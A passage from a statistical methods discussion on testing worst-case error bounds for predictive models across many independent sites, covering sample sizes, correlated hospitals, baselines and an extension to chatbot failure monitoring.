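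Like tests on collected data, the study would need many sites. If the figure held at all of 29 independent sites, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that it holds at 90% or more of such sites. If it failed at three of 60, they could say with the same confidence only that it holds at about 88% or more. Hospitals in the same network share doctors, software and habits, so 60 hospitals in six networks would provide far less evidence than 60 independent ones. Jeong and Rothenhäusler found that some tissues deviated in similar ways in gene-activity data from 44 human tissues, perhaps because they came from the same donors.

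Each site's sample also has to be large enough to estimate its error rate precisely. With 200 cases and a true error rate of 6%, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so it can exceed a worst-case figure of 7% by chance. The analysis should allow for this sampling error instead of counting every such site as a failure.

A reported worst case of 100% would have perfect coverage but be useless, so the researchers should also report how far the figures lay above the actual losses. They should also compare the figures with simpler alternatives: the ordinary test score, a random-shift interval, the average loss divided by the share, and a worst case over variables picked at random. Where a figure was lower than the actual loss, the split into slack and changed conditional loss would show whether the experts had allowed too small a shift or the model had become worse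 on the same kinds of case.

For a chatbot, the sites could be business customers, countries or months. This would work for common failures such as wrong answers. Rare failures would seldom appear in any one customer's sample, so the researchers would have to compare forecasts of them with the total across all customers.
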